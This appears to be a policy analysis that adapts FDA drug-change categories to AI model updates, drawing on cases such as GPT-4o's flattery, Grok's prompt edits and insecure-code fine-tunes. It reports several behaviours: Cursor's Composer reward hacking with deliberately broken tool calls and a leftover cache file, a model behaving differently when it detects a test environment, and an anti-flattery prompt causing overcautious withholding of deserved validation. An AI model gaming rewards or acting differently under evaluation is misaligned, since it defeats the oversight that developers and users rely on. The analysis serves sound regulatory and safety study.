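| 26 March 2026 | A fault repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetful and repetitive answers | 10 April |
| 16 April 2026 | A new prompt instruction limited the length of answers | Worse programming | 20 April |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, which sent many more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code with this model during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and some had many, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. The fault never affected more than 0.18% of requests on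 Amazon's cloud service and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's, a difference that counting lines of code would not have revealed.

The third fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. That fault appeared only with certain models and certain numbers of requests handled together, and it could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools.

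Anthropic tested these changes and tried them on small groups first, but its tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and each fault had different symptoms. Users' complaints eventually led the company to investigate. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use.

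Anthropic described all of this as a loss of quality and did not report any dangerous answers. But if refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, a fault that removes the most likely word might occasionally cause a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Testing refusals after a serving change would be an easy way to find out.

The 2026 cases were closer to ordinary product decisions. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made Claude Code slightly less capable but much faster, and the company thought this was a good trade until users disagreed. The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop only later, when Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also adds a longer trial period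 and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable.

### What would predict the exceptions

The best available clue to a fine-tune's risk is probably what its training examples suggest about the kind of assistant that would give those answers. Training on six thousand harmful answers takes about as much compute as training on six thousand correct ones, so compute doesn't distinguish them. A reviewer who read a sample of the data would catch blatantly bad advice but probably not subtly wrong advice, and would miss examples that are harmless in themselves but weaken the model's refusals.

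A developer with access to the model's internals can look for earlier signs of misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal response to test questions before fine-tuning could help predict its scores on them afterwards. These methods are promising, but customers who fine-tune a model through a developer's website usually can't see its internals. The first method also requires researchers to know already what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

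The risk of a prompt edit depends less on its length than on how many conversations it reaches and what it can override. A line telling Grok to match the tone of other people's posts is about as long as one asking for shorter answers, but it lets strangers influence the chatbot, so someone should test it with hateful posts before release. For serving changes, removing an old safeguard or workaround is a warning sign, especially if nobody fully understands why it worked.

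Training rewards need scrutiny even when the developer intends them for a small part of a product. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, as OpenAI explained in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, but further training spread the habit to the rest of ChatGPT. The habit did little harm, and no drop in test scores drew attention to it. A reward that accidentally favoured bad medical advice could spread in the same way, and users would find the bad advice harder to notice than the mentions of goblins.

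## Sorting AI changes into the drug categories

The size of a change to an AI model is a poor guide to its effects, so the illustrative classification below follows the FDA in sorting changes by kind and potential for harm. No regulator or developer uses this classification, and people could reasonably place several of the changes differently.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) contains the closest published proposal. It suggests three triggers but does not set their thresholds. A large gain in ability, a marked shift in refusals or a new dangerous ability would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in the model's answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. The developer would have to log any change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool, within a fixed period, whatever its effect.

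*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and similar machines, sorts changes into two levels. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to core behaviour or physical authority may need a renewed evaluation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European research centre CERRE, recommends that the EU publish example lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. It also groups changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the people who oversee it.

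Abraham and Bucknall's first two triggers depend on test results. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that a gain in ability is probably a good sign of some risks, but such triggers have a drawback because the gain can be measured only after the modification. The trial classification instead follows the FDA by setting the category in advance, based on the kind of change. Test results can raise the category but not lower it.

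### Established conditions for a model

A list of established conditions for an AI model would need to cover both what goes into the system and how it performs on safety tests. The rest would be supportive information, as in ICH Q12.

| Element | Established condition | Supportive information |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The exact file | Logs from the first round of training |
| Later training | The reward signals, their relative weights and the sources of data | The order of the examples |
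| System prompt | The full text that the model receives | Earlier drafts |
| Tools | What the model may do with each tool, and which actions a person must approve | The layout of the approval screen |
| Safety filters | The subjects each filter covers and how strict it is | The filter's speed |
| Computing effort | The highest limit that testers used | The average time per answer |
| Serving software | The numerical precision and the code that chooses each word | The number of servers |
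| Test results | Named safety tests, their pass marks and the method of grading | Scores on general benchmarks |

Such a list is of little use if nobody can tell which version it describes. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that let other firms' programs use their models. All nine offered versioned model names, but only Anthropic's safety reports named a fixed version, and some figures in those reports were the highest scores from several internal versions. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one the company had tested. Such a check seems technically feasible. Replicate, a hosting company, already identifies each model by a code computed from its contents, so any alteration produces a different code.

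Serving software is the hardest element to define. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) lists changes that cannot substantially alter a model's behaviour, such as a different storage format or new chips that leave the output unaffected. But a developer may not be able to tell whether the output is unaffected. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026), just grouping requests differently for processing changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's answers in open-ended chat. A developer therefore has to measure how much the old version's answers vary without any update before it can attribute a difference to the new software.

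Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count better prompts or new tools as modifications of the model, because the weights stay the same. This definition suits their question of when a modified model becomes a new one under the AI Act. But using it to decide what to test would leave out both Grok failures.

### Eleven changes

The categories here keep the FDA's names. The reviewer could be a regulator, such as the EU's AI Office, or an independent auditor where no law provides a regulator.

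Each change needs one of three records. For a full new evaluation, the developer repeats its safety tests and re-examines the whole case for release. For a comparison, it runs the same tests on the new version, the current version and a reference version, which is the last one that had a full evaluation. For a short assessment, it writes down what changed, why it expects no effect and what it checked.

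| Change | Category | Reason | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new base model under an old product name | Prior approval | Few of the old results carry over | Full new evaluation |
| A tool that lets the model act, or removing the person who approves its actions | Prior approval | The model's mistakes take effect directly | Full new evaluation |
| A fine-tune on harmful or flawed answers | Prior approval | Bad behaviour may spread to other subjects | Full new evaluation |
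| Dropping or replacing a safety test, or loosening its pass mark | Prior approval | Later faults may go unnoticed | Comparison, using both the old and new tests |
| A new reward signal | CBE-30 | Training may encourage something nobody intended | Comparison |
| A fine-tune on ordinary data | CBE-30 | Refusals may weaken | Comparison |
| A prompt edit affecting tone, opinions or whom the model trusts | CBE-30 | It reaches every conversation at once | Comparison, including hostile users |
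| A higher limit on computing effort | CBE-30 | The model may manage tasks it used to fail | Comparison at the new limit |
| A stricter safety filter | CBE-0 | It should reduce harm but may block people who need help | Comparison on harmful and legitimate requests |
| New serving software meant to leave answers unchanged | Annual report | Any effect would be accidental | Short assessment, with a check of refusals and of the prompt the model receives |
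| A prompt edit correcting a shop's opening hours | Annual report | It affects one harmless fact | Short assessment |

The row most open to dispute is the one for fine-tunes on ordinary data, where a 30-day wait may seem excessive because Domingues and colleagues found that such fine-tunes caused almost no broad misalignment. But Usama and Qadir's experiments suggest that even narrow updates usually change answers outside their intended area. They specified in advance which questions each update was supposed to affect, then compared the old and new models' answers, mainly on multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. When they fine-tuned models for a particular subject or policy, only about 7–36% of the changed answers fell within the intended area.

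One of their medical updates raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 percentage points but changed 9.9% of the answers there. Some changes were improvements and others were new mistakes, so they largely cancelled out. A developer comparing only average scores would have seen only the slight gain.

Usama and Qadir also contained the spread by training the new version to copy the old one's decisions on other prompts. With a few hundred to a few thousand samples, they could show that at most 5% of the answers outside the intended area had changed. For example, a company whose model only sorts insurance claims could build this test into a change protocol and report later fine-tunes in a lighter category. The method did not work for open-ended chat, where no update passed the test.

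### What a comparison should contain

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. It suggests counting how often two versions handle the same request differently, for example when one answers and the other declines. If the versions differ on 30 of 1,000 requests, the rate is 3%, and somebody should read those 30, some of which may be improvements. The count misses changes in an answer's content, so the developer has to score that separately.

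Some comparisons need only simple tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests starting with these, because a model that fails them may be too weak to pose the risk in question. If a model cannot answer multiple-choice questions about handling viruses, the developer can probably skip a laboratory study. This works for dangerous abilities but not for flattery, because a good result on a simple test is little evidence that a model won't flatter users.

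*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample record for a fine-tune after which a model's rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. The record gives evidence for a possible cause inside the model but lists the point in training when the shift began as unknown. It also leaves open whether the change is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act, which sets no numerical threshold. Such a record would be more useful to a reviewer than a table of passed tests because it shows where the developer is still unsure.

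### Keeping the safety case current

Some developers justify a release with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the literature on safety cases for AI alignment for leaving out upkeep after release, which safety engineers in other fields expect.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case state the model version, setting and level of ability it covers, and the events that require reassessment. Without such a mechanism, even a good case "degrades silently" as the system changes. Company policies can be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that allows updates to safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and calls for more detail on what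 would make an update necessary.

A developer can also list the assumptions behind its case, with the evidence for each, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) proposes for models of AI risk. If one assumption is that the model cannot run programs, anyone adding a tool that runs them can see which argument to redo. The list also helps when the developer has changed nothing but, for example, criminals have invented a new kind of attack. The workshop report warns that updating only on fixed dates can be too slow in busy periods and wasteful in quiet ones.

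*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that updates the safety case after each round of tests. Regulators or accredited outsiders would check the updated case, and a registry would store the approved versions. This would save much clerical work, but someone would still have to judge whether the new test scores support the existing safety argument.

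### If tests replace control of the inputs

A developer that doesn't want to report every new reward or data source could ask to leave them off the list of established conditions and rely on its safety tests to catch any harm. In the blending example from the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q12* (2020), a company made a similar trade when it installed an analyser, and it then needed prior approval to change the analyser's principle.

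The same rule should apply to the questions, the pass marks and the grader. Developers often use another AI model to grade answers, and a more lenient grader can raise the scores even if the tested model hasn't changed. To replace the grader, the developer would run the old and new graders on the same answers and explain any disagreements to the reviewer.

Abraham and Bucknall warn that when tests are fixed, companies may train their models to do well on them while behaviour drifts elsewhere. They suggest rotating the questions or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them private, though neither would fully solve the problem. Rotation would be impossible if every new question needed prior approval, so the reviewer could instead approve the subject, the difficulty, the grading and a procedure for drawing new questions. The developer could then replace questions without further approval.

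The rules for when to test a model also need protection from unannounced changes. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines how AI developers have changed their safety frameworks. In announcing its move to periodic Risk Reports, Anthropic gave the new schedule but did not say it had dropped its old trigger, a fourfold increase in compute.

### The fast route for safety improvements

AI developers need an equivalent of the FDA's CBE-0 route for extra controls, because they should not have to wait 30 days to deploy a filter that stops a model from helping with an attack. OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt edit to reduce flattery would also qualify.

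A stricter filter can still do harm. If it blocks every conversation that mentions suicide, a person in distress may get a refusal instead of a helpline number. If it blocks questions about software flaws, it may stop people trying to fix them. A stricter prompt can also overcorrect. One against flattery made GPT-6 Astra withhold validation that users deserved. The developer should therefore test legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, though in an emergency it could do so in the days after the release.

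The fast route should cover only changes that add a restriction and leave the existing ones in place. Replacing a filter doesn't qualify, even if the developer considers the new one stricter. The old filter may have caught problems that nobody remembers, much as Anthropic's workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. A replacement belongs in CBE-30, and loosening a filter needs prior approval.

### The GPT-4o update

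The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal, so it would have been a CBE-30 change requiring a comparison. The comparison would have revealed the model's flattery only if it included a test for flattery, which a reviewer could have requested. RADE's count would probably have missed the fault, since the model was still answering the same requests.

The choice of reference version also matters. The March version was already too flattering, so comparing the April update with it alone would have made the update look less serious. The required record would probably have caught the fault if it had included the expert testers' unease, which would have moved the update up to prior approval.

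*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, recommends changing one thing at a time, for instance by trying a new model with the old prompts first. That makes it easier to find the cause of a fault. Making the April changes one at a time would not have been enough, because each had looked beneficial by itself.

### The two Grok edits

The May 2025 edit added instructions for what Grok should say on a political topic, so it is also a CBE-30 change. Requiring a record would not have caught it, because the employee bypassed xAI's review and would not have written one. A technical lock that let xAI's servers run only prompts matching an approved copy would have been more useful. It would have kept the edited prompt from running, unless the same employee could also alter the approved copy.

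In July, an update to the code that supplied Grok's instructions introduced the fault. The engineers could in good faith have classed the update as serving software and put it in the annual report, the lightest category. But that category's short assessment includes a check of the prompt the model actually receives. That check would have shown that the old instructions had returned, which would have moved the update to CBE-30. A comparison that included hateful posts would then very likely have exposed the problem.

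### The insecure-code fine-tune

Betley and colleagues knew that their 6,000 code examples contained security flaws, so a developer who described the data honestly would have needed prior approval and a full evaluation. Testers who asked about subjects other than programming would easily have noticed the model advising users to electrocute themselves. Some models trained on the same kind of data scored zero on the usual questions for emergent misalignment, so they could have passed a short test.

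A customer might have believed the data were ordinary Python examples. The fine-tune would then have been a CBE-30 change, and the comparison could still have caught the fault.

Training on the version of the data written for a security course would also have needed prior approval, although it caused little broad misalignment. Requiring approval here would be a fairly burdensome false alarm. A developer that often trains models on such material could avoid repeated false alarms by agreeing on a change protocol.

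### Who decides the category

The developer has to choose the category first, since it knows the most about the change. Under the FDA's rule, the agency can spot a wrong category during the 30-day wait. AI developers could publish a dated log of all changes, including minor ones, so that an auditor could check a sample. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that a safety certificate state the version, settings and form of release it covers, define what counts as a material change, and become invalid automatically when such a change occurs.

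A full log would suit auditors better than users. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that telling users about every change would overload them, and propose notifying each group only when a change passes a threshold that matters to its work. A doctor may need to know that a model now recommends urgent care less often, but not that it runs on new chips.

Customers may notice effects that the developer cannot. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses the rating to decide how readily to sound an alarm. The first system's developer retrains it on more recent patients, as its approved plan allows, and its ratings improve. The second system may now sound the alarm at the wrong times, although nobody has changed it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest that customers write down how the model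 must behave in their product, test each update against those requirements, and block updates that fail. Customers can do this only if the supplier keeps the old version available.

### Understating and splitting changes

A developer that wants to avoid a review can choose a different technique. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company might adjust a model through prompts instead of a fine-tune, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same. The company would gain little from this under the trial classification, which puts a prompt edit that affects behaviour in the same category as an ordinary fine-tune. Rules based on computing power are easier to avoid because developers can use techniques that improve a model while using less training compute, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains.

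Another method is to split a large change into small ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest scoring a model on several abilities and adding up the absolute differences between two versions. Suppose the limit is 10 points, and each update raises one ability by 3 points and another by 1. Each update moves the model only 4 points, but after three updates it is 12 points from the original and exceeds the limit. Counting only the largest difference in any one ability would give 9 points, which is still under the limit. The sum works only if the developer keeps comparing new versions with the original. It also covers abilities but not behaviour, and Pacchiardi and colleagues left tendencies such as flattery to future work.

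CERRE suggests that the EU consider periodic reassessments to check whether small updates have together become a substantial modification. It also warns about the cost, and about rules so broad that companies stop improving their systems. Apple and Microsoft, both CERRE members, supported or advised the series containing the paper, although CERRE states that its research is independent. The warning is still reasonable, because a developer that fears a review may leave a known fault in place.

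A developer can also hide one serious change among many trivial ones. The Code of Federal Regulations requires drug companies to list every change in a supplement or annual report. An AI developer could likewise list every change in an update and put the whole update in the category of its most serious change, or a higher one if the changes might interact.

### When the record is in doubt

An AI developer that conceals failed tests or knowingly misdescribes a change should face something like the FDA's validity assessment. The lighter reporting categories rely on the developer's own account of what it did, so it should not be allowed to use any of them until an outsider has checked the record.

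An accident calls for a narrower response than fraud. If biology test questions leak into the training data, the developer's tests for flattery may still be sound. The developer could lose use of the lighter categories only for changes that might affect biological risk, and regain it after running new questions on both the reference version and the current one. Treating an accident like fraud would also give developers a reason to keep quiet about leaks.

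If applied strictly today, the penalty would fall on almost every developer, because outsiders cannot confirm that any of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study serves the model it tested. It would be fairer to give developers time to introduce fixed version codes first. A developer under investigation should still be free to return immediately to an earlier version that passed a full evaluation, unless that version's record is in doubt.

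## Weekly and five-hourly updates: where the scheme breaks

A 30-day wait works only if the developer's updates are more than 30 days apart. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, says it can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, about every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company does this. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

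### Composer's update loop

Each cycle starts with the version of Composer that customers are using. Cursor records how they respond to its work and turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals. It then adjusts the model's weights and runs the new version through several sets of tests, including CursorBench. If it finds no significant decline, it releases the new version.

Cursor updates this quickly because this kind of training works best on data from the version being adjusted. Data from an older version makes training harder and makes Cursor more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

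In a trial on live users, updates to Composer 1.5 made its edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. These figures show that programmers liked the results, but they are weak evidence about security, because a programmer may keep code for years without noticing a vulnerability in it. Jackson and colleagues do not mention a test for insecure code among the checks before release.

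Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. It often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor originally threw out training examples that contained a broken call. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, since it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

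The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it began asking the user clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Such questions are often sensible, but nothing in the reward limited them, and Composer would have edited less and less if Cursor had not noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. A fault that grows like this might be almost invisible in a comparison of two versions made five hours apart.

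Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they are trying to get something done and will complain. This is a fair point about broken tool calls, but it is less convincing for faults that users like or cannot see, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

Later versions found cleverer tricks in training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an exercise in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, but it found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the missing code from that. Cursor caught this with AI monitoring tools. Tests before release have a related weakness. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, said the model can sometimes tell an artificial environment from a real one and behaves differently in the artificial one.

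### How often chatbots change

Composer is an extreme case, but the major chatbots also change often. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*, the company changed the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's personality on 22 January 2026 and updated the model's style on 10 February. It updated GPT-5.3 Instant twice in March and added GPT-5.5 to ChatGPT on 23 April. That is about one announced change every three weeks. The evidence for weekly updates is thinner. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a blog post from a seller of car accessories, quotes Elon Musk as saying that Grok was getting major upgrades every week.

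Customers may not know that a model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In a small trial by Chishti and colleagues, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one for safe encoding the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure, though models also vary from one attempt to the next.

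A developer also cannot assume that newer versions are safer. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four model families and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Claude remained the least harmful family overall. For GPT models, the rate rose by 18% for requests that included images but fell by 4% for text alone, so someone who tested only text would have concluded that the models had improved.

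A serious evaluation takes much longer than five hours. The EU's code suggests about four weeks for most risks. Composer could go through some 134 versions in that time, so the evaluators would be reporting on a model that customers had stopped using almost a month earlier.

### The queue

The number of updates waiting for review is the length of the wait divided by the time between updates. For a 30-day wait and weekly updates, that is 30 ÷ 7, or about four.

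| | Weekly updates | Five-hourly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Versions in a year | 52 | 1,752 |
| Updates pending during a 30-day wait | About 4 | 144 |
| Updates pending during a four-month wait | About 17 | 576 |
| New versions during a four-week evaluation | 4 | About 134 |

A regulator would need a very large staff to review each version. One model updated every five hours would generate more filings in a year than the 1,411 prior-approval supplements the FDA received for all brand-name and biological drugs in fiscal 2024.

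Later updates in a queue also depend on earlier ones. If a reviewer rejects the first of four weekly updates, the developer must rebuild the other three or show that they do not share the fault. Cursor could not queue Composer updates this way without changing its training method, because it trains each version on customers' use of the one before. Under the current method, a 30-day wait would limit Cursor to about 12 versions a year.

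### Small losses that add up

Suppose a developer lets each update raise the rate of bad answers by up to 0.5 percentage points over the previous version. If 52 weekly updates each use the full allowance, every one passes and the rate rises by 26 points in a year. With five-hourly updates, the same rise takes 11 days. If the developer instead compares each version with a fixed reference, the second such update fails, because the total rise is 1 point and the allowance is 0.5.

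Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. They allowed an update to lower either sensitivity or specificity by up to 5 points if it improved the other. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between them, so both fell by 1.25 points every two updates. When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended up significantly below where they had started.

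Comparing every update with one fixed version can also fail. In another simulation, the software improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. A regulator that compared each update only with the original did almost as badly as one that approved everything, because a version could lose much of the earlier improvement and still beat the original. Comparing each update with the last version gave the best average performance here. The methods that controlled the decline in the first simulation and also did well in the second compared each update with every version approved so far.

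Keeping every version of Composer for comparison would be cumbersome. One of the methods that Feng and colleagues tested also names benchmark versions, each of which must prove better than the previous one. A developer could adapt this by comparing each update with the original, the latest version and the current benchmark. The simulations assumed that the patients and the source of data stayed the same, which is unlikely for a chatbot that users keep finding new uses for.

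### How many answers a test needs

A comparison also needs enough answers to tell a real decline from chance. Suppose a model gives bad answers 1% of the time, and the developer wants to know whether an update has raised this to 2%. It chooses a test that wrongly flags a harmless update 5% of the time and catches a real rise to 2% in 80% of cases. The number of independent answers it needs from each version is roughly:

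n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,800

The first two numbers come from the standard bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A computer can produce and grade 3,600 answers quickly, but a specialist who spent two minutes on each would need 120 hours, or three working weeks. Detecting a rise in a rare fault from 0.01% to 0.02% takes far more answers, about 185,000 per version.

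If none of the updates is harmful, 52 such tests a year still give 2.6 false alarms on average, and 1,752 give about 88. A developer that receives a false alarm every four days may start ignoring alarms. It can demand stronger evidence by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). To keep the same chance of catching a real rise, it then needs about 4,600 answers per version for 52 tests a year, or 7,000 for 1,752. Even the larger test is only about four times the original size, so automated testing can probably keep up.

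The harder problem is making the answers independent. Kaplan asked most questions in six wordings and treated all six as one unit, because a model tends to answer them alike. At worst, 1,800 reworded prompts might provide only as much information as 300 separate questions. Asking both versions of the model the same questions can make a comparison several times more sensitive. Kaplan also recommends first comparing two sets of answers from an unchanged model, which shows how much apparent change is noise.

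A large test can still miss a fault if it uses the wrong settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was partly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it seemed no worse than a model trained on correct advice, even with three-quarters of its training data harmful. When reasoning was switched off, bad behaviour increased steadily with the share of harmful data. Kaplan caused these changes deliberately in small models, so routine updates may have different effects. But a developer that lets customers turn reasoning down should test both settings, which doubles the testing.

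As with Imvaria's 300 patients, reusing the same questions lets the developer learn what passes. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), written partly by FDA staff, builds on a method that corrects for the number of updates and reports results only in coarse steps, so that each test reveals less. The paper's version also accounts for the similarity between successive updates. It approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods while controlling the rate of bad approvals.

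Testing only the answers most likely to have got worse would take less work, but nobody has found a dependable way to pick them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several signals, such as the shift in the probabilities a model gives to its words. On one set of programming problems, that signal worked fairly well for one update of the Qwen models and much less well for the next.

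### Which parts still work

Any step that takes people longer than the time between updates will fail. That rules out waiting periods, separate review of every filing, and expert studies of every version. With weekly updates, a developer's own staff might still manage a short review, but with updates every five hours, nobody could read the results before the next version was ready.

The automated steps can continue. Cursor already tests each version before release, as drug companies must assess each change. Software can write the log, so 1,752 entries a year are manageable, and an auditor can check a sample. The developer can also compare new versions with fixed references however often the model is updated, provided it keeps the old versions and runs them under the same conditions.

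A reusable change protocol, which ICH allows for drugs, suits Composer particularly well. A reviewer could approve the data source, reward, tests, pass marks and total decline allowed from the reference version. Any five-hourly update that met these terms would only need to be recorded. A new base model, tool or reward would fall outside the protocol.

Cursor's repairs to its reward would then be CBE-30 changes under the trial classification. During the 30-day wait, Cursor could stop the loop and go back to an earlier version without the fault, since it would make no sense to keep training on a faulty reward. Customers would miss a month of small improvements, which seems acceptable for the sake of checking a change that affects every later version.

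ICH also suggests that managers track how often their quality staff reject a proposed change. The equivalent for Composer would be the share of new versions that fail the tests. If all 1,752 versions in a year passed, an auditor should ask whether any version could have failed.

### Batches and gradual releases

A developer could release small updates as usual and send one version a month for a full evaluation. This would keep the workload manageable, but a fault introduced just after one version went to the evaluators would be live for about four weeks before they received the next version and another four before they finished evaluating it. The developer would need automated tests in the meantime, much like the lighter tests in the EU code.

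The developer could also release updates together each month, so that customers use only fully evaluated versions. Security fixes would still need a faster route. For Composer, monthly releases would mean training on older data. Grouping updates would also make faults harder to trace, as OpenAI found when it combined several apparently beneficial changes in April 2025.

In a gradual release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and withdraws it if something goes wrong, which limits how many people a fault can reach. This works for problems that show up quickly, and Cursor usually hears from a user within an hour of suggesting an edit. But users took up to two days to expose the flattery in GPT-4o, and in that time Composer could have gone through nine more versions. The developer would then have to find which version introduced the fault and restore an earlier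 one.

Cursor expects this delay to grow, because Composer will take on longer tasks and users may check on it only every few hours. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Each version would then have fewer users to notice its faults, and an auditor would have to follow several series of updates instead of one.

### Approving a product that keeps changing

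Besides being frequent, AI updates make it hard to identify the product being regulated. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse release. They argue that it works for drugs partly because a molecule is easy to identify. A fine-tune or new surrounding software can alter an AI system's risks, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product.

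This also makes evidence harder to combine. Reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug form one large sample, but a year of complaints about Composer could concern more than a thousand versions, most of them used for only a few hours. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of large samples and well-defined risks may be the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and how to measure it, but nobody has equally reliable warning signs of an AI catastrophe.

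Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers over products already on sale, and review before sale came only in the 1930s. They suggest that regulators could likewise start with lighter AI rules and learn from them, although they admit that a severe accident might happen before regulators have learned enough.

A scheme without a veto would lose a valuable incentive. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a company tests more when it needs permission to sell, and behaves better when it will need permission again for its next product. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a similar point and adds that rich technology firms can budget for fines. Promises to test after release are easier to break. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the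 makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

Regulators could compromise by approving the update process, which would let them keep their veto but use it only once for many updates. The FDA's change plans for AI devices work this way. However, the regulator would have to specify its criteria in advance so that developers could design a protocol to meet them, and the American government apparently does not do this. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal rules, reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria.

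The process also has to stay fixed after approval. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. If a developer can rewrite its protocol as easily as its model, approval of the original protocol offers little protection.

### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company, which would avoid the question of what counts as a new model. Its sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or running. Between those disclosures, it might also have to report major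 decisions about a new model, a change to an old one or a new training method.

This suits frequent updates because the company could cover hundreds of versions in one disclosure and would gain nothing by calling a new model an update. The law could also address risks that a product filing would not show, such as poor security or a dishonest employee in charge of the tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say that drugs, unlike AI, do not usually become riskier after leaving the factory. They compare AI developers with banks, where one procedural failure can make a safe product dangerous overnight. The contrast with drugs is true of a pill that has already shipped but less true of the next batch, as valsartan showed. Drug regulators also inspect the company's quality system, so they already regulate both the product and the firm.

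Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a developer would still have to classify changes by judging which decisions were major, and OpenAI would probably not have reported the GPT-4o update as a major decision. They accept that measuring new capabilities and risks would remain difficult, but they think regulators should spend their effort on that problem instead of on defining a model.

They also warn that a law triggered by dangerous findings would discourage developers from looking for them. The trial classification has the same weakness, because a bad test result moves a change to a stricter category. It needs a list of compulsory tests so that a developer cannot avoid review by skipping the test its model is most likely to fail.

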